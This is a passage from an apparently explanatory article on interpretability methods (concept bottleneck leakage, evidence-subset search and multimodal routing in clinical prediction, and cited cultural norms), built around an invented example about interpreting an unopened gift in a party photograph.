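which pulls all images with the same concept label towards the same score. A larger γ makes the bottleneck stricter. The table gives accuracy on the final task.

| Task | No concepts | Standard bottleneck | Strictest bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object shape (MPI3D) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
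| Animals (AwA2) | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Accuracy fell only slightly in the last three rows, where the penalty also removed little information about unlisted attributes. On CIFAR-10, the standard model's scores resolved 18.5% of the uncertainty about attributes missing from the concept list, beyond what the listed concepts explain, and the strictest model's scores still resolved 17.6%. On MPI3D, the share fell from 28.1% to zero, and accuracy collapsed too.

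Moreau and colleagues built a bottleneck model that used a photograph, an abstract and 195 concepts to sort news articles into sport, music, food and technology. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" separated food articles from music articles, although athletics has little to do with either. Their model, f-CBM, adds a penalty on such task leakage and a more flexible second stage. On this task it reached 97.7% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a similar model without a bottleneck. The gap was much larger for 15 bird species, where accuracy was 91.3% without a bottleneck, 79.3% for f-CBM and 66.2% for a version whose second stage learned only from the concept labels.

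f-CBM's low leakage scores are unsurprising, since its training minimised one of them. Better evidence of low leakage is that f-CBM was the only one of the four designs compared on the news articles that consistently improved as the researchers replaced predicted concepts with labelled values. But other neural networks had supplied those values. If they mistakenly rated wrapped presents as signs of an unhappy host, a bottleneck that copied the mistake would show no leakage.

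High accuracy is weak evidence that the named concepts matter. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in the original image encoding, the classes will probably remain separable when each image is represented only by its scores along random, meaningless directions. The number of directions needed is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions in the encoding.

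Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against eliminating leakage because concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leaks will often be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a strict bottleneck scored 47.6%, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled entries scored 73.3%. The leaky model still responded well to corrections when its training included a penalty for wrong answers given after all the concepts had been set to their true values. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species matched the strict model's, about as many as two strict models shared with each other.

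This is a good argument for using leaky models as classifiers that people can correct. Leaky models help an auditor less, because the extra 26 points presumably come from unnamed entries, which could include an assumption about gifts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled leakage about the task but never leakage between concepts. For the party photograph, leakage between concepts does seem worse. If "present wrapped" raised the score for "host unhappy", the record would list the assumption as an observation.

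### Searching for a small set of inputs

A record can list parts of the input instead of concepts. Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Evidence*, predicted whether patients in intensive care would die in hospital, using the first 24 hours of data from 74,829 stays in the MIMIC-IV database. The units of evidence were hourly windows of vital signs and laboratory results, and short passages from radiology reports. One network scored the measurements, another scored the reports, and the model converted the sum of the two scores into a probability.

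The search starts with no units, tries adding each candidate, and keeps the eight best sets. It repeats this until a set reproduces the full prediction well enough or has ten units. Each set gets

score = C + S − 0.05K.

The score is C + S − 0.05K, where C is the probability of the original prediction when the model receives only the selected units, K is the number of units, and S is 1 minus the difference between the probability of death given those units and the full model's. Suppose the full model puts the risk of death at 0.86 and three units give 0.80. The score is 0.80 + 0.94 − 0.15 = 1.59. If a fourth unit brings the risk to 0.84, the score rises to 0.84 + 0.98 − 0.20 = 1.62, so the fourth unit is worth adding.

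With five units, the AUC was 0.800, against 0.806 for the full input, and the predicted probability differed from the full model's by 0.04 on average. Taking the five units with the highest individual scores doubled that difference. But SHAP did as well as the search at five units and was clearly worse only with very small sets.

These results show that the listed units are enough to reproduce the prediction, but not that they are necessary. When Nnamdi and colleagues removed only the five units, the model's confidence in its original prediction fell by just 0.11 on average. The remaining data supported most predictions nearly as well, much as the candles and the prompt could each give the child's age.

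The record also leaves things out by design. The model always receives findings from the latest chest X-ray and heart tracing, and the search can't remove or list them. Because each unit is a whole hour of measurements, the record also doesn't show which measurement in that hour mattered.

In one case, eight hourly windows brought the match with the full prediction to 0.840, short of the required 0.9. The search then added a report passage about fluid in the lungs, and the match fell to 0.833. Nnamdi and colleagues present the passage as clinical grounding for the prediction, and a doctor would probably find it the most convincing entry in the record. But the search must add something at every step until it stops, so the passage may be there even if it didn't support the prediction.

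The search is more useful for deciding which predictions to check, because it ran out of steps for 30.2% of false alarms but only 7.2% of correctly predicted deaths. Nnamdi and colleagues have tested it only on models that process each kind of input separately and combine the results at the end. A vision-language model mixes image and text in every layer, so the method would need changes before anyone could use it on the party photograph.

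### Separate routes for combinations of inputs

Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, keep combinations of inputs apart inside the model. Their inputs are structured measurements, clinical notes and chest X-rays. Each has its own route, each ordered pair has another (notes updated with the X-ray is a different route from the X-ray updated with notes), and one route combines all three. That makes ten. For each diagnosis, the model adds up the routes' vectors:

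decision = Σ Rᵣ αᵣ eᵣ

Here eᵣ is the vector from route r, αᵣ is how active the route is for this patient, and Rᵣ is its weight for this diagnosis. The weights add up to 1.

On MIMIC-IV data, the model reached an AUC of 0.80 for predicting deaths in intensive care (6,677 stays) and an average of 0.78 for predicting 25 diagnoses (11,230 stays). The best competing design scored 0.77 and 0.75, so the readable structure did not obviously reduce accuracy.

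The weights can still be misleading. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes, the route for the X-ray updated with notes received 40% of the weight. The researchers then removed one input at a time and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed cases and false alarms.

| Inputs available | F1 for acute cerebrovascular disease |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.61 |
| No X-ray | 0.60 |
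| No notes | 0.12 |

Someone reading the weights would credit the X-ray with part of the prediction, although the model hardly needed it. The design separates the routes but not the information within each one. This route mixes the X-ray and the notes through attention, so its vector can consist mostly of information from the notes.

Hooman and colleagues suspect a shortcut based on keywords in the notes. They may be right, but relying on the notes could also be sensible, because doctors don't diagnose strokes from chest X-rays, and the notes include radiology reports that may describe a brain scan.

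The removal test is also hard to interpret, because part of any drop in performance may come from disrupting the model rather than from the missing information. Removing the notes disables six of the ten routes without retraining the model. For predicting deaths, structured measurements alone gave an AUC of 0.76, but measurements with X-rays gave only 0.70, even though extra information shouldn't make a good predictor worse.

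### Retrieved passages and stated norms

The clinical records list evidence but have no entry for a norm. Retrieval is one way to add such an entry. The system searches a collection of documents, puts the best-matching passages into the prompt, and asks the model to cite one for each claim. For a party in Jakarta, it could find the Cultural Atlas's advice that Indonesians don't open gifts immediately and cite it next to the conclusion.

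A citation lets an auditor check whether the cited passage exists and supports the norm. It doesn't show that the model got the norm from that passage, since a model can write a claim from stored knowledge and then attach a passage that fits.

Retrieval can also introduce a cultural default. If the user names no country, the system might search for "when do hosts open gifts" and find a page about American birthday parties. The default would then come from the search engine and the document collection instead of the model's weights. This is still an improvement, because the auditor can see which page the system used and object to it.

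A developer who doesn't use retrieval can put the norm in the prompt or have the model write it on a separate line before the conclusion. If the norm is in the prompt, the auditor can see what the model received. Having the model write the norm is easier to do for every photograph, but what it writes, like its other explanations, may leave out what influenced the answer.

### A record for the unopened present

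The record below is an invented example that combines these ideas. The second column is for a user who names no country, and the third is for one who adds "This party is in Indonesia".

| Entry | No country named | Indonesia named |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A box on the table is wrapped, with its ribbon tied | The same |
| Location in the image | Rectangle from pixel (210, 150) to pixel (280, 205) | The same |
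| Norm | Hosts open gifts at once unless they don't want them | Hosts do not open gifts immediately on receiving them |
| Source of the norm | None, supplied by the model | Cultural Atlas, *Indonesian Culture* |
| Conclusion | The host did not like the gift | The photograph doesn't show whether the host liked the gift |
| What would change it | An opened present, or a custom of waiting | A visible reaction to the gift, or a family custom of opening gifts at once |

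The second column already tells the auditor something that no heat map could, namely that the conclusion rests on a norm without a source. But each entry is only a claim about how the system works until someone alters it and reruns the later stages. These are the tests for the second column:

| Entry | Alteration | Result if the record is accurate | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
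| Observation | Change "wrapped" to "opened" in the record but leave the photograph alone | The conclusion changes | The last stage gets this information from somewhere else |
| Location | Cover the rectangle, then cover an equal area elsewhere | The observation disappears only in the first case | The detector relies on the surroundings |
| Norm | Substitute a custom of waiting, then add an unrelated custom about tea | The conclusion changes only in the first case | The last stage applies its own norm, or reacts to any edit |
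| Source | Supply a passage that states a custom of waiting | The norm changes and cites the passage | The norm comes from the weights whatever the passage says |
| Conclusion | Keep the other entries fixed but swap in a photograph with a frowning host | The conclusion stays the same | Evidence is bypassing the record |
| What would change it | Make each listed change, then some unlisted ones | Only the listed changes alter the conclusion | The list is wrong or incomplete |

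A developer can stop the last stage from bypassing the record by giving it only the record's text and not the photograph. Even then, the wording can convey information that the record doesn't state. If the detector learned to write "still wrapped" for frowning hosts and "wrapped" for smiling ones, the last stage could learn to treat "still" as a sign of dislike. Restricting the detector to a fixed list of phrases would prevent this, but the record would then omit anything the list doesn't cover.

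Features inside each component can still be entangled. This matters most for the choice of norm, because the auditor can't check that choice against the photograph. If the system picked an Indonesian norm because of a guest's batik shirt, the record would show the norm but not the shirt. The record would need another entry for the cue that suggested the culture, and the auditor would have to test that entry too.

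A wrong norm can also pass every test in the table, so someone who knows the custom has to check it. If a retrieved page misstates the Indonesian custom and the system follows it, each alteration will have the expected effect but the conclusion will still be wrong. A citation may make this worse, because models followed false norms more often when the prompt attributed them to a guide to local customs.

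### Building in the record or testing from outside

The strongest argument for building a record into the system is that the auditor gets an assumption to check for every answer, without anyone having to think of it first. A record also makes errors easier to fix. An operator who finds a wrong norm for Jakarta can correct it once in the collection, and the correction will apply whenever the norm is used to interpret later photographs.

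However, somebody has to decide in advance what the record can contain. The bird results show how much harm an incomplete list can do, and customs are harder to list than the colours of a bird's wings. A system restricted to recorded information would have to drop claims that its vocabulary can't express, and relaxing that restriction would let unrecorded information affect its claims. A record can also make people trust a system more than they should, as the routing weights for strokes could have done if Hooman and colleagues hadn't also removed the inputs.

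Testing from outside works on models that people already use, including those whose developers would never accept a loss of accuracy. It measures what the answer depends on rather than relying on the model's own account. But the tests have to be repeated for each kind of claim, and often for each photograph.

Developers have no agreed test for certifying a record. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that recommend products or videos, lists the lack of a common standard for checking generated explanations among the field's unsolved problems. A built-in record therefore doesn't replace outside tests such as the alterations in the table, which check one entry at a time.

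The extra work seems most worthwhile where a system makes the same few kinds of claim many times and experts can review the norms, as in screening forms or medical images. For open-ended questions about family photographs, a complete list of norms is unrealistic. A simpler rule would catch the error in the gift example. The system could describe the wrapped present, but it would need a sourced norm before claiming anything about what the host felt.
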